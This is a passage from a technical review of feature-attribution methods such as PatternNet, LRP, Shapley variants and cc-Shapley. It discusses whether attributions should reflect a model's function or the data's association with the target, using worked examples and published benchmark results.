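The term in brackets is a single number, so the later layers can change only the length or sign of the result, which always lies along c. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which hides any change in length.

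Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of matrices without negative entries approach rank 1 under fairly general conditions. Each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of them, so the columns become closer in direction. The proof applies to deep Taylor decomposition and to the version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions.

For PatternNet, the convergence comes from the pattern formula, which multiplies a weight vector by the covariance matrix. This is one step of power iteration, which finds the direction in which data vary most by repeating the multiplication. Suppose two inputs share most of their variation, and the rows of their covariance matrix are (5, 4) and (4, 5). A neuron that uses only the first input has the weights (1, 0) and the pattern (1, 0.8), and one that uses only the second has the weights (0, 1) and the pattern (0.8, 1). The weight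 vectors are at right angles, but the patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Passing them through one more layer with the same two patterns raises the similarity to 0.9997. In VGG-16, almost every pattern matrix was more than six times as strong in its main direction as in the next strongest.

Sixt and colleagues remark that this might be desirable for PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal's direction. That is plausible if there is only one signal to recover. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs needs different directions for the two, and a method that returns the same direction for both cannot explain either prediction.

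They could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, whose rule uses the products of weights and patterns. But they observed that these products had a much more dominant main direction than the weights alone, and that some of these directions lined up between successive layers. They acknowledge that this part of the argument rests on a single set of patterns.

They also measured convergence directly, with a quantity they call cosine similarity convergence. It works as follows:

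1. Pick a layer and replace the scores arriving there with random numbers.
2. Do this a second time with different random numbers.
3. Pass both vectors back towards the input and compute their cosine similarity at each layer.

The similarity between the two results approaches 1 as the backward pass converges and the starting vector stops mattering. Sixt and colleagues followed 1,000 such paths over 200 images, using VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. All methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99 except the basic version of LRP, which is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than PatternNet, but still exponentially.

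This is strong evidence that PatternAttribution's maps do little to explain why a deep network chose one class over another. It also suggests how the method could have scored best on the patch-removal test. Sixt and colleagues note that the photographs in common benchmarks usually contain a single kind of object. A map that highlights this object will cover patches that matter to the prediction, even if the map would be the same for any other class.

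### The backward rule and the choice to explain data

The failure comes from the backward rule, not from the aim of explaining the data. Guided BackProp and LRP do not use data to separate signal from noise, yet most versions of them fail in the same way. DeepLIFT does not have this fault, but it converged when Sixt and colleagues changed its rule so that positive and negative scores could no longer mix between layers.

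Conversely, a pattern that one computes directly from a network's final output does depend on the last layer. Suppose that one hidden neuron computes x1 − x2, which equals the brain signal, and another passes on x4, which is noise. If the last layer selects the first neuron, the pattern of the output is (1, 0, 1, 0). If somebody changes the last layer so that it selects the second, the pattern becomes (0, 0, 0, 1).

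A backward pass can keep this dependence too. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, divide the input into signal and distractor, as Kindermans and colleagues did, but estimate the signal from the network's output downwards instead of separately for each neuron. At each layer, they fit a linear function that reconstructs the layer's activity X from the signal S that they have already reconstructed in the layer above. Leaving aside a small penalty, its coefficients are

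W = Cov(X, S)·Cov(S)⁻¹.

This is the formula for patterns from brain imaging, with the signal from above replacing the model's outputs. Deng and colleagues report that their maps are very sensitive to a change of class, unlike those of most modified backward rules. That removes one obstacle to fidelity but not the others. For the four-sensor model, their formula gives (1, 0, 1, 0), so it still credits x3, which the model doesn't use.

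### A different reading of the same maps

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that researchers had been expecting the wrong thing from modified backward rules. It proposes that the map these rules produce is a partial copy of the input that shows the information the network used, not a set of scores for the inputs.

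Their explanation begins with the rectifier, which leaves a neuron active only if its weights point to the same side as the input. Rules such as Guided BackProp discard negative terms during the backward pass, which leaves a sum of weight vectors from active neurons. If the weights point evenly in all directions and there are enough neurons, this sum points towards the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer. They also show, under further assumptions, that a good match in one layer improves the match in the layer below.

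This would explain why randomizing the later layers has so little effect, since random weights also reproduce the input. It would also explain good results in deletion tests, because a pixel with a high score activates many neurons. In the VGG-16 experiments, maps from an untrained network resembled the whole photograph, while maps from the trained network kept the bird's outline but lost background details such as leaves and branches.

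Zheng and colleagues consider their account better than that of Sixt and colleagues, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers can alter the map. To test this, they set most of the weights to zero instead of randomizing them. In the dense layers, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the incoming connections. The maps then lost much of their content. The test shows that the insensitivity has limits, but it does not refute the earlier theory, because that theory's theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros. A better argument for Zheng and colleagues' account is that it covers Guided BackProp, which the earlier theorem does not.

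The theorem does not by itself establish that the maps show the information used in a decision. An untrained network produces a nearly complete copy of its input without having learned anything, so a map's resemblance to the input does not show that the network used what appears in it. Only what a trained network leaves out can be informative. In one relevant test, Zheng and colleagues fed Guided BackProp maps back into an image classifier and measured how much its decision changed. When the decision changed little, the classifier's original answer was more often correct.

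Their analysis covers Guided BackProp, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and the related method RectGrad, but not PatternNet or PatternAttribution, which replace or rescale the weights with quantities estimated from data. It is therefore an open question whether the new reading justifies the pattern methods.

### Fidelity and standard brain maps

A brain-scan experiment seems to show directly that attributions can agree with the data only by being less faithful to the model. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, trained networks to recognize what a person was doing or feeling from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. In the three data sets, 44 people moved parts of their bodies, 44 viewed different kinds of images, and 58 experienced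 pain or thought about a romantic rejection. The networks' average accuracy on new people ranged from 84.5% to 95.6%.

The researchers compared nine attribution methods on agreement with the data and fidelity. For agreement, they computed how much information each attribution map shared with a standard brain map, made by testing each voxel separately for an association with the mental state. For fidelity, they ran a deletion test, in which they set increasing numbers of the highest-scoring voxels to zero and recorded when the network's accuracy first fell to chance.

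The two measures favored different methods:

| Methods | Agreement with standard brain maps | Fidelity in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided BackProp, Guided GradCam | higher | lower |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, LRP, gradient times input | lower | higher |

Thomas and colleagues explain the result by redundancy. Neighboring voxels tend to be active together, so a mental state may involve a large cluster while the network needs only part of it. A perfectly faithful map would then mark only that part. The remaining voxels are like x3. The argument is sound within its limits.

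But the experiment did not compare explaining the model with explaining the data, because all nine methods it tested start from the network's response to its inputs and none is pattern-based. The plain gradient, which for a linear model is the filter, fell on the brain-map side of the trade-off. If the trade-off were between functional dependence and association with the target, the gradient should have fallen on the other side.

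Part of the gap in fidelity comes from the test. If the model is linear, the test matches gradient times input by construction, just as it matched one score on the loan data. The plain gradient leaves out the voxel's value. Thomas and colleagues also used the gradient's absolute size, so it can rank a voxel highly for counting against the correct answer, and deleting such a voxel improves the network's prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input and keeping the sign was enough to move it from the less faithful group to the more faithful one.

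The agreement with brain maps is also open to doubt. The scans given to the networks were already maps of brain activity, and the researchers averaged the attributions with the same statistical procedure they used for the scans. A method that returned its input unchanged would therefore reproduce the standard brain map without describing the network. Guided BackProp, one of the two methods that agreed best with the brain maps, is also among those that Zheng and colleagues found to copy the input.

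But copying cannot be the whole explanation. When Thomas and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, the maps from Guided BackProp changed more than those from most other methods, whereas copies would not have changed. This is consistent with the finding that Guided BackProp ignores later layers, because randomizing the whole network also changes the early layers that its maps depend on.

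The journal version, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (2023), also compares the explanations with predictions of where each mental state should appear in the brain, which a program derived from 13,459 published imaging studies. The same trade-off appeared. The result therefore depends less on one statistical analysis, but copying is still possible, because the scans themselves should also agree with published findings.

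Both versions recommend integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for understanding the network's decision, and the gradient or Guided BackProp for studying how brain activity relates to mental states. The first recommendation fits the evidence. The second is less well supported, because the methods were judged by how closely their attributions resembled a standard brain map, which is already available without a network. To be useful here, the attributions would have to add something to that map, and resembling it cannot show that they do.

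## Whether association with the target is a sound test of correctness

Thomas and colleagues judged attributions partly by how closely they matched a map of single-voxel associations. The statistical association property (SAP) makes a similar comparison a condition of correctness. It allows a method to mark an input as important only if that input, taken alone, is associated with the target. This requirement keeps users from mistaking a suppressor for a sign of the target. But as a general test of correctness, it rejects some correct explanations and accepts some misleading ones.

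### Inputs that matter only together

Suppose the target y is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, a and b, so y is 1 if exactly one coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. Whether a shows heads or tails, y is 1 half of the time, depending on b. Knowing a alone therefore doesn't help predict y, and the same is true of b, but knowing both determines y. A model that computes the exclusive-or makes no errors and depends on both inputs, but a method with the SAP can't mark either as important.

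People hope attributions will reveal interactions, among other things. Haufe and colleagues mention a disease that depends on a complex combination of unknown genetic factors. A classical statistical analysis might miss this combination, but a trained model might use it. If the combination works like an exclusive-or, a method with the SAP will miss it too.

This problem arises in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark by researchers who support the SAP. In each class of its XOR task, the T and L shapes are each positive in half of the images and negative in the other half. Every pixel therefore has the same distribution in both classes, so under the SAP none of the 4,096 pixels could be important.

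The benchmark still counts the pixels of both shapes as important, because it accepts an input that has a statistical association with the target "or is associated to it by construction". Clark and colleagues write that, for this task, their set of important pixels is equivalent to the one that *Scrutinizing XAI* defines, but that is wrong if one applies the definition to single pixels. Adding "by construction" gives the sensible answer but loses the SAP's main practical advantage, which is that anyone with enough data can check it without knowing how the data arose.

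The usual reply is that exact cancellation is rare. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a real relationship can be constructed so that it leaves no statistical association, but they consider such cases rather irrelevant in practice. In the coin example, an association appears as soon as one coin is unfair. If b shows heads 60% of the time, y is 1 in 40% of cases when a shows heads and 60% when a shows tails.

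The reply is weaker when the coin is only slightly unfair. If b shows heads 51% of the time, the two figures are 49% and 51%, and a significance test needs about 20,000 records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reply also undermines the case against suppressors, because if exact independence is unrealistic, then most real suppressors pass the SAP.

*Scrutinizing XAI* concedes a related problem with photographs. If objects of every class can appear in the same places, individual pixels may look alike across classes, and the information about the class may lie only in the dependencies between pixels. Wilming and colleagues leave a definition for such cases to future work.

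### Scores that need no model

A table of correlations between each input and the target passes the SAP, even though the table would be the same whether the laboratory's model computed x1 − x2 or just read x3. The SAP also doesn't limit the size or sign of the score for an input associated with the target, so a score of −1,000 for x1 would pass.

Haufe and colleagues' answer is that the condition is necessary and not sufficient. This is a good answer, but it means that only a failure is informative. To establish that scores belong to a particular model, one has to add further conditions, and some of the axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues are compatible with the SAP while others are not:

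- Sensitivity(a) conflicts with it. For the model x1 − x2, the axiom requires a nonzero score for x2, while the SAP rules out marking x2 as important.
- Sensitivity(b) is compatible with it, because the axiom only requires zeros for inputs that the function never depends on.
- Completeness is also compatible with it. When the output is 1 and the baseline is zero, the scores (1, 0, 0, 0) add up to the output and satisfy both Sensitivity(b) and the SAP.

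A method that meets all the compatible conditions assigns importance only to x1 in this model. Its scores would not show that the model needs x2 or that x3 also contains the brain signal.

The answer is harder to defend when a benchmark uses association with the target as its ground truth. Wilming and colleagues note that, in the linear case, the covariance between each input and the target is enough to achieve optimal performance on their measures. A method that doesn't use the model at all can therefore get the best score. Clark and colleagues recognize that a model may use only some of the informative pixels, and that an explanation showing only the pixels it uses would be equally correct. They added a measure that does not penalize explanations for leaving out the others.

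### Faulty and unfair models

The SAP also prevents a method from reporting that the badly fitted model x1 − x2 + 0.5·x4 relies on x4, which is noise. Testing for association on the training data might hide this conflict, because the model may have given x4 a weight due to a chance correlation in that data. The correlation would disappear on new data.

The same problem can have worse consequences in the hiring model. The unfair version computes skill − 0.5·g, where g is the group label. If job performance depends only on skill, g is independent of the target, so a method with the SAP must leave g off the list of important inputs. A regulator who relied on that list would miss the discrimination.

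Haufe and colleagues include checks on protected attributes among the purposes of attribution, and they argue that the SAP is necessary for all the purposes they discuss. The hiring example is a counterexample. They would reply, correctly, that a nonzero score for g is ambiguous, because the model may be using g to remove a distortion from the test score. But the regulator would still have a reason to investigate, which a score of zero would not provide.

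A better reply is to change the condition to refer to the model's output instead of the target. The pattern already meets this condition. In the earlier examples, it credits x4 in the badly fitted model and g in the unfair one. It does not credit the suppressor x2, or g when g only corrects a distorted test.

With this change, the SAP would no longer ensure that an important input carries information about the target, which was its original purpose. The change also does not help with the exclusive-or, where each coin is independent of both the output and the target.

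### Confounded inputs

A real association with the target can still mislead if it comes from a confounder, a variable that influences both the target and another variable and so creates an association between them. Wilming and colleagues give watermarks in image classification as an example of confounding and point out that a model may perform worse on new data where the confounder is absent.

Suppose that one photographer took most of the horse pictures in a collection and watermarked them. Watermarks appear on 80% of the horse pictures and 10% of the others, and the two classes are equally common. A model that looks only at the watermark is right on 85% of these pictures. In a collection with the same class balance but no watermarks, it is right on 50%. The watermark passes the SAP in the first collection but not in the second, where it has no association with the class. The result of the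 test therefore depends on which data the user considers relevant.

Haufe and colleagues reply that a method must recognize inputs associated with the target before it can be used to find confounders. If a method credits suppressors, a highlighted watermark may be either a shortcut or a nuisance that the model removes. If the method has the SAP, the user can rule out that the watermark is completely uninformative and ask whether its association with the target will hold elsewhere. This is an advantage, but Haufe and colleagues agree that telling a confounded input from a genuine cause or effect of the target requires knowing how the data arose.

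Choosing an action requires the same knowledge. *Feature salience* warns that methods which credit suppressors will lead people to propose interventions that cannot change the target. Methods with the SAP can also lead to such proposals. A symptom passes the association test because it is associated with the disease that causes it, but treating the symptom may not change the disease.

### What to hold fixed

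Sensor x2 fails the SAP only because the SAP uses marginal association. If it instead required association with the target when all other inputs are fixed, x2 would pass and x3 would fail.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, this conditional version closely matches the way the weights arise. Let rⱼ be the part of input j that the other inputs cannot predict linearly. The weight is then

wⱼ = Cov(rⱼ, y) / Var(rⱼ).

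For x3, the other sensors can predict the brain signal, so r₃ is just the noise e, which is uncorrelated with y, and the weight is 0. A weight is nonzero exactly when the input still correlates with the target after the contribution of the other inputs is removed. The filter therefore passes a linear conditional test by construction, while the pattern fails it because it gives x3 a nonzero value. The choice between marginal and conditional association largely determines which attributions count as correct.

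*Scrutinizing XAI* defends this test by arguing that inputs with only a conditional association are often of little interest. That depends on the user. An engineer deciding which sensors to install, for example, has good reason to care about x2.

Another defence of marginal association is that, unlike conditional association, it does not depend on which other inputs are in the data file. The conditional association between x2 and y appears only when the laboratory also records x1, while their marginal association is the same either way. But marginal association depends on how people select the data. Suppose that y and d are normally distributed and the laboratory keeps only recordings in which x1 is positive. The correlation between x2 and y is then −0.47 instead of 0, so x2 passes the SAP. The cause is collider bias, which is an association between two variables created by selecting on or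 fixing a common effect of both, or a consequence of that effect.

A more principled defence would be to reject only the conditional associations that come from colliders. This would rule out the association between x2 and y, which comes from fixing their common effect x1, but not the association in the coin example, because the two coins jointly determine the target.

The data alone cannot always show whether a feature helps to cause the target or only disturbs a measurement of it. Suppose that y and b are fair coins and a device scrambles y by recording a = y exclusive-or b. Recovering y requires undoing the effect of b on a, so b plays the same role as the heartbeat. In the original example, a and b determined y. In both cases, (a, b, y) takes the values (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), each with probability one quarter, so no test of association, marginal or conditional,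 can distinguish the two.

### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe propose using causal knowledge for this purpose. Haufe also helped develop the SAP. They hold that scores must ignore inputs unrelated to the target, but argue that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough because inputs can interact.

The example given for this is faulty. It uses two independent fair coins with values 0 and 1 and a target y = x1·x2, and neither coin is supposed to have any importance on its own. But y is 1 half of the time when x1 is 1, and never when x1 is 0. Since the average of y is ¼, the single-input importance of x1 is x1/2 − ¼, which is either ¼ or −¼. If the target is instead the exclusive-or of the two coins, neither has any importance on its own, so the conclusion is right even though the example is wrong.

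Their method, cc-Shapley, is short for "causal context Shapley". An ordinary Shapley value based on observed data averages differences of the form

I_S(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S].

The context S is a set of other inputs whose values are already known, and the difference is how much the expected target changes on learning Xⱼ as well. The new method sets the context instead of observing it:

I_do(S)(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

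The cc-Shapley value of Xⱼ is the weighted average of these differences over all contexts. For n inputs, a context with |S| members has the usual Shapley weight, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. The input being scored is still observed, and only the context is set.

Martin and Haufe illustrate the method with the patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The full equation for the blood glucose reading G is

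G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U.

C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. U is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. C and Y are independent.

Take a patient with a reading of 140 after eating 85 units of carbohydrate. Applying Bayes' rule to the equation gives these probabilities of diabetes:

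| What is known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| nothing | 15% |
| carbohydrate only | 15% |
| glucose only | 61% |
| both | 21% |

The glucose reading looks alarming on its own, but breakfast accounts for 34 points of it. Learning the carbohydrate intake first doesn't change the probability, and learning it after the glucose reading lowers the probability by 41 percentage points. The ordinary Shapley value for carbohydrate is the average of these two changes, about −0.20. Someone who thinks this score describes the disease might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

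Now suppose somebody sets the glucose value to 140, whatever the patient ate. The value no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so learning the carbohydrate intake leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. Carbohydrate gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. Nothing else in the example influences carbohydrate intake, so setting it has the same effect on the calculation as observing it, and the score for glucose does not change.

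| Score for this patient | Glucose | Carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-input importance | 0.46 | 0 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0.26 | −0.20 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0.26 | 0 |

Collider bias arises because a large breakfast can explain a high reading, so diabetes is less needed to explain it. When the reading is set rather than observed, neither breakfast nor diabetes explains its value. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, setting the reading deletes the arrows into G, so breakfast and diabetes no longer have a common effect that could link them. Martin and Haufe prove that setting a context never opens a previously closed connection between an input and the target.

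The scored input must remain observed because glucose does not cause diabetes. Setting glucose would cut its link to the disease and leave it with no importance. Martin and Haufe show that do-Shapley, a related method that sets the scored input as well as the context, gives both inputs a score of zero in this example.

Treating the two differently means the scores need not add up. The ordinary values sum to 0.06, the rise in probability from 15% to 21%. The cc-Shapley values sum to 0.26, which is not the patient's total change in risk because it leaves out carbohydrate's share.

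In the coin example, the method's scores also depend on the causal graph, even when the data are identical. When a = 1 and b = 0, so that y = 1, each coin gets a score of ¼ if both coins cause y. If y and b cause a instead, a gets ¼ and b gets 0. However, each coin with a nonzero score is independent of the target, so these scores violate the SAP. Martin and Haufe state that cc-Shapley has the SAP if every independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph. The exclusive-or breaks that assumption.

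Experiments with cc-Shapley show that the method works as designed. One compared the coefficient of an input with and without a second input as context in 3,000 random linear systems. When the second input acted mostly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient considerably, while setting it did not. In another simulation, body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but when the index was high, its ordinary Shapley values were negative, while its cc-Shapley values were positive.

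Martin and Haufe also used measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph. For two of the proteins, the cc-Shapley values were closer to the single-input importance than the ordinary Shapley values were. This is weak evidence that cc-Shapley values are better, because nobody knows the correct values for these data. Martin and Haufe also computed the cc-Shapley values on samples from a causal model they had fitted themselves.

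### What cc-Shapley requires and leaves out

To use cc-Shapley, one generally has to know which variables cause which, including the target's place in this causal graph. Martin and Haufe also assume that there are no hidden common causes. Given the graph, an analyst can estimate how each variable depends on its direct causes and then simulate the interventions. An algorithm can recover the graph from data in special cases, such as linear systems with noise that is not normally distributed, but this usually requires expert knowledge. Each variable must also have the same meaning throughout the data, unlike pixels in ordinary photographs.

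The number of contexts doubles with every additional input. Each input has 128 possible contexts in a problem with 8 inputs and 524,288 in one with 20. In its basic form, the method fits two models for each context, and Martin and Haufe did not study faster approximations.

These fitted models only estimate expected values of the target, and the formula does not include the trained model that a user might want to explain. In the four-sensor example with normally distributed quantities, the readings (3, 2, 1, 0.5) have cc-Shapley values of (1.25, 0, 0.5, 0), whichever model the laboratory uses. Sensor x3 gets credit even if the model ignores it, and x4 gets none even if the model wrongly relies on it. The method therefore does not answer the objection about faulty models.

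Martin and Haufe mention that the model's output could replace the target, either by treating the output as an estimate of the target or by adding it to the graph as an effect of the inputs. They prefer to leave the model out. Adding the output to the graph would give the suppressor a nonzero score again. For the best model in the breakfast example, the patient's carbohydrate score would be about −0.26, because the output depends on the carbohydrate entry even after somebody has set the glucose value. Setting the context removes collider bias but not an input's direct effect on the model's output.

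### A criterion based on the model alone

Marques-Silva and colleagues test attributions without using the target or the data distribution. Their criterion is logical relevancy, the stricter standard that Létoffé and colleagues later used to correct Shapley values. It relies on two kinds of explanation for a single prediction. An abductive explanation is one of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction, as described earlier. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of inputs that can change the prediction when they vary and the others stay fixed.

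For the exclusive-or with a = 1 and b = 0, the only abductive explanation is {a, b}, because neither value alone guarantees the result. The contrastive explanations are {a} and {b}, because changing either coin changes the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input irrelevant if it occurs in no explanation of either kind.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that an input occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, so it is enough to check one kind. The two kinds are linked because fixing a set of inputs can guarantee the prediction only if the set includes at least one member of every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the members of one contrastive explanation could vary, and the prediction could change.

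*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) turns this into a test by arguing that a feature should get no importance if no feature selection method can pick it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) defends the test by arguing that a score of zero for a relevant input may lead users to overlook it, and a nonzero score for an irrelevant input may lead them to analyze something unimportant. Supporters of the SAP also worry about misleading high scores, but they define an unimportant input differently. The logical test is also stricter because it counts unjustified zeros as errors. Giving every input a zero passes the SAP but fails the logical test if any input is relevant.

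| Input and model | Associated with the target alone | Associated with the target when the other inputs are fixed | Associated with the output alone | Logically relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin a, exclusive-or model | no | yes | no | yes |
| x2, model x1 − x2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| x3, model x1 − x2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| x4, model x1 − x2 + 0.5·x4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Watermark, model that reads only the watermark | yes | depends on the other pixels | yes | yes |

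Logical relevancy correctly identifies whether the model can use an input to make a prediction, even when the model is faulty. But it gives x1 and x2 the same status, so it cannot show which of them contains the brain signal. It also does not measure how large an input's effect is. If the output is a number that the explanation must guarantee exactly, a weight of 0.0001 on x4 makes that sensor as relevant as x1.

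## What tests with known informative inputs have found

To compare attribution methods by experiment, researchers need data in which they know which inputs an attribution should highlight. They usually make such data by adding a signal to noise and recording which inputs contain it. Rick Wilming, Stefan Haufe and their co-authors have run several sets of such experiments. They judge an attribution by whether it highlights inputs that carry information about the target. This criterion assumes the position that supporters of the statistical association property (SAP) take in the dispute.

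### Linear images with a suppressor

The earliest experiments, in *Scrutinizing XAI*, used images of 8 by 8 pixels. Wilming and colleagues built each image x from three ingredients:

x = λ1·a·y + λ2·d·ρ + λ3·η

The target y is the class, 1 or −1. The signal pattern a has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ varies randomly between images. The noise η is correlated across all the pixels, and the factors λ set the strength of each component. The upper left corner therefore resembles sensor x1, the upper right resembles the heartbeat sensor x2, and the lower left resembles x3.

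The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They counted a pixel as informative if the signal pattern was nonzero there. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

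At the strongest signal, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, the linear pattern and the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) scored close to 1, while Shapley values and LRP did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even though the classifiers had become almost perfect. Permutation importance and LRP assigned more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. A harder version of the test removed the lower left blob, which forced the classifiers to rely more on the suppressor. The methods that assign importance to suppressors then became markedly less precise.

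These results agree with the analytic proofs and show that the problem persists with 64 inputs and limited data. They are not independent evidence that patterns are better explanations, because the linear pattern estimates a, which defines the right answer. If the right answer were instead the set of pixels with a nonzero weight, the gradient would be correct by definition.

Wilming and colleagues also noticed that PatternNet's maps for single images barely resembled those images and looked much like its average map. For a linear neuron this must happen, because the image can change only the size and sign of the estimated signal. Giving every image the same map works well when the informative pixels are in the same place in every image.

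### Nonlinear tasks

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, includes a task in which the shapes move from image to image. In the original comparison, Clark and colleagues also used a task in which the shapes dim the noise instead of adding to it, and a third type of background made from photographs. They tested 16 attribution methods on linear, fully connected and convolutional models that were at least 80% accurate. As controls, they used two edge detectors, the image itself and random numbers.

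The scores varied so much between tasks and models that Clark and colleagues declined to name a best method. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on the XOR task, where both shapes appear in fixed positions in every image. The XOR result covers only the fully connected network, because the convolutional one did not train reliably in the software that these methods required. Both methods did worse when the shapes were shifted and rotated at random. This is consistent with how they work, since a covariance estimated from all the training images blends every position where a shape can appear.

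A simple edge detector beat nearly every attribution method on shifted shapes with smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues had strengthened the signal in this task until the models could classify the images, and they caution that this made the shapes stand out unusually clearly.

Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with uncorrelated noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. But in three of the four tasks, the shapes were also fainter with smoothed noise. Signal strength dropped from 0.64 with uncorrelated noise to 0.04 with smoothed noise in the dimming task, and from 0.575 to 0.375 in the task with shifted shapes. The fourth task, XOR, used the same strength for both, so the later PatternLocal experiment, which gradually replaced one kind of noise with the other in that task, is better evidence that suppressors cause the decline.

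Models that predict equally well can also produce very different attributions. On shifted shapes with smoothed noise, the fully connected network was right in 99.5% of cases and the convolutional network in 100%, yet their maps did not match the shapes equally well. Clark and colleagues see this as a reason for distrust. But the difference is to be expected if attributions are meant to show how a model's output depends on its input, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. If the ground truth is based only on the data, such a difference has to count as an error in at least one of the maps.

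### Decorrelating the inputs first

Suppressors like x2 help a linear model only because the inputs are correlated, so a possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tests this on small XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise, using 16 attribution methods. Whitening multiplies the inputs by a matrix W, chosen so that the new inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1:

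WΣxWᵀ = I

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The researchers chose transformations that match each original pixel with a new one, so they could still draw the scores as an image.

Three closely related transformations, including one called sphering, restored the average scores almost to the level for uncorrelated noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. Cholesky whitening removes from each pixel what the pixels earlier in the ordering predict, while partial regression, which is not strictly whitening, removes what all the other pixels predict. The improvement differed considerably between attribution methods and between models.

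The paper's mathematical analysis of two inputs gives the opposite ranking. Only partial regression reduces the suppressor's weight to zero, while sphering leaves it with some weight. Sensors x1 = y + d and x2 = d show why. Sphering uses W = Σx^(−1/2), which turns them into

z1 = 0.89y + 0.45d and z2 = −0.45y + 0.89d.

The best model is now 0.89·z1 − 0.45·z2, which again equals y. The second input's weight is now half the size of the first's, rather than equal to it. But z2 contains some brain signal, so its weight no longer violates the SAP. The mistake is to plot the score for z2 at the position of x2, which still contains no brain signal.

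Partial regression replaces x1 with x1 − x2 = y, so the model needs nothing else. The paper states that this will not hold with more inputs, but for the best linear model it does, provided that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. The weight on the part of input j that the others cannot predict is then

(Σx⁻¹)ⱼⱼ·Cov(xⱼ, y).

The first factor is always positive, so the weight is zero exactly when the original input is uncorrelated with the target. In the four-sensor example, the weights are (2, 0, 1, 0), which are zero in the same places as the pattern. The disappointing experimental results must therefore have another cause. Three of the four tasks were nonlinear, and smoothing makes each pixel so predictable from its neighbors that little remains for a model to learn from.

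Cholesky whitening also succeeds with two inputs if the suppressor comes first, because it then leaves d unchanged and reduces x1 to y. The weight given in the paper is nonzero for this order too, apparently because the paper reorders the covariance matrix but not the class means.

Even when whitening works, the scores describe a model trained on transformed inputs, so they cannot explain a model already trained on the original ones. Whitening also does not change the output's functional dependence on the original inputs, since adding 1 to the x2 cell still lowers the final output by 1.

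### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark when a network distinguished horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and they concluded that the network had learned to rely on it. This became a prominent example of how attributions can reveal shortcuts. The result did not establish whether LRP would also have highlighted a watermark that carried no information.

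The experiments in *Feature salience*, from February 2026, address this gap. The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and prepared a pale, translucent watermark made of a logo and lettering. They created three versions of the data:

- informative: the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- uninformative: it is on 50% of each
- absent: no photograph has it

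For each version, they trained 25 convolutional networks and tested them on new photographs from all three versions. The table shows the classification AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat.

| Watermark in training | Tested on informative | Tested on uninformative | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
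| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row perform much worse when the watermark stops predicting the class, which shows that they learned the shortcut. A useful attribution method should distinguish them from the networks in the second row.

The researchers tested five methods. Integrated gradients and LRP-ε, a basic version of LRP, were two of them. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions differently, and Deconvolution is the DeConvNet method described earlier. For each of 1,440 test photographs, they computed attributions both with and without the watermark, took the absolute value of every score, and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW):

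RIW = average score of the watermark's 1,983 pixels / average score of all pixels

A value of 2 means these pixels get twice as much credit as the average pixel. The researchers compared four possible explanations for a high RIW, each with a different prediction.

| Hypothesis | When the watermark should score high |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Mainly when it was informative in training |
| Suppression | Also when it was uninformative in training, because networks learned to cancel it |
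| Novelty | Only when it was absent from training |
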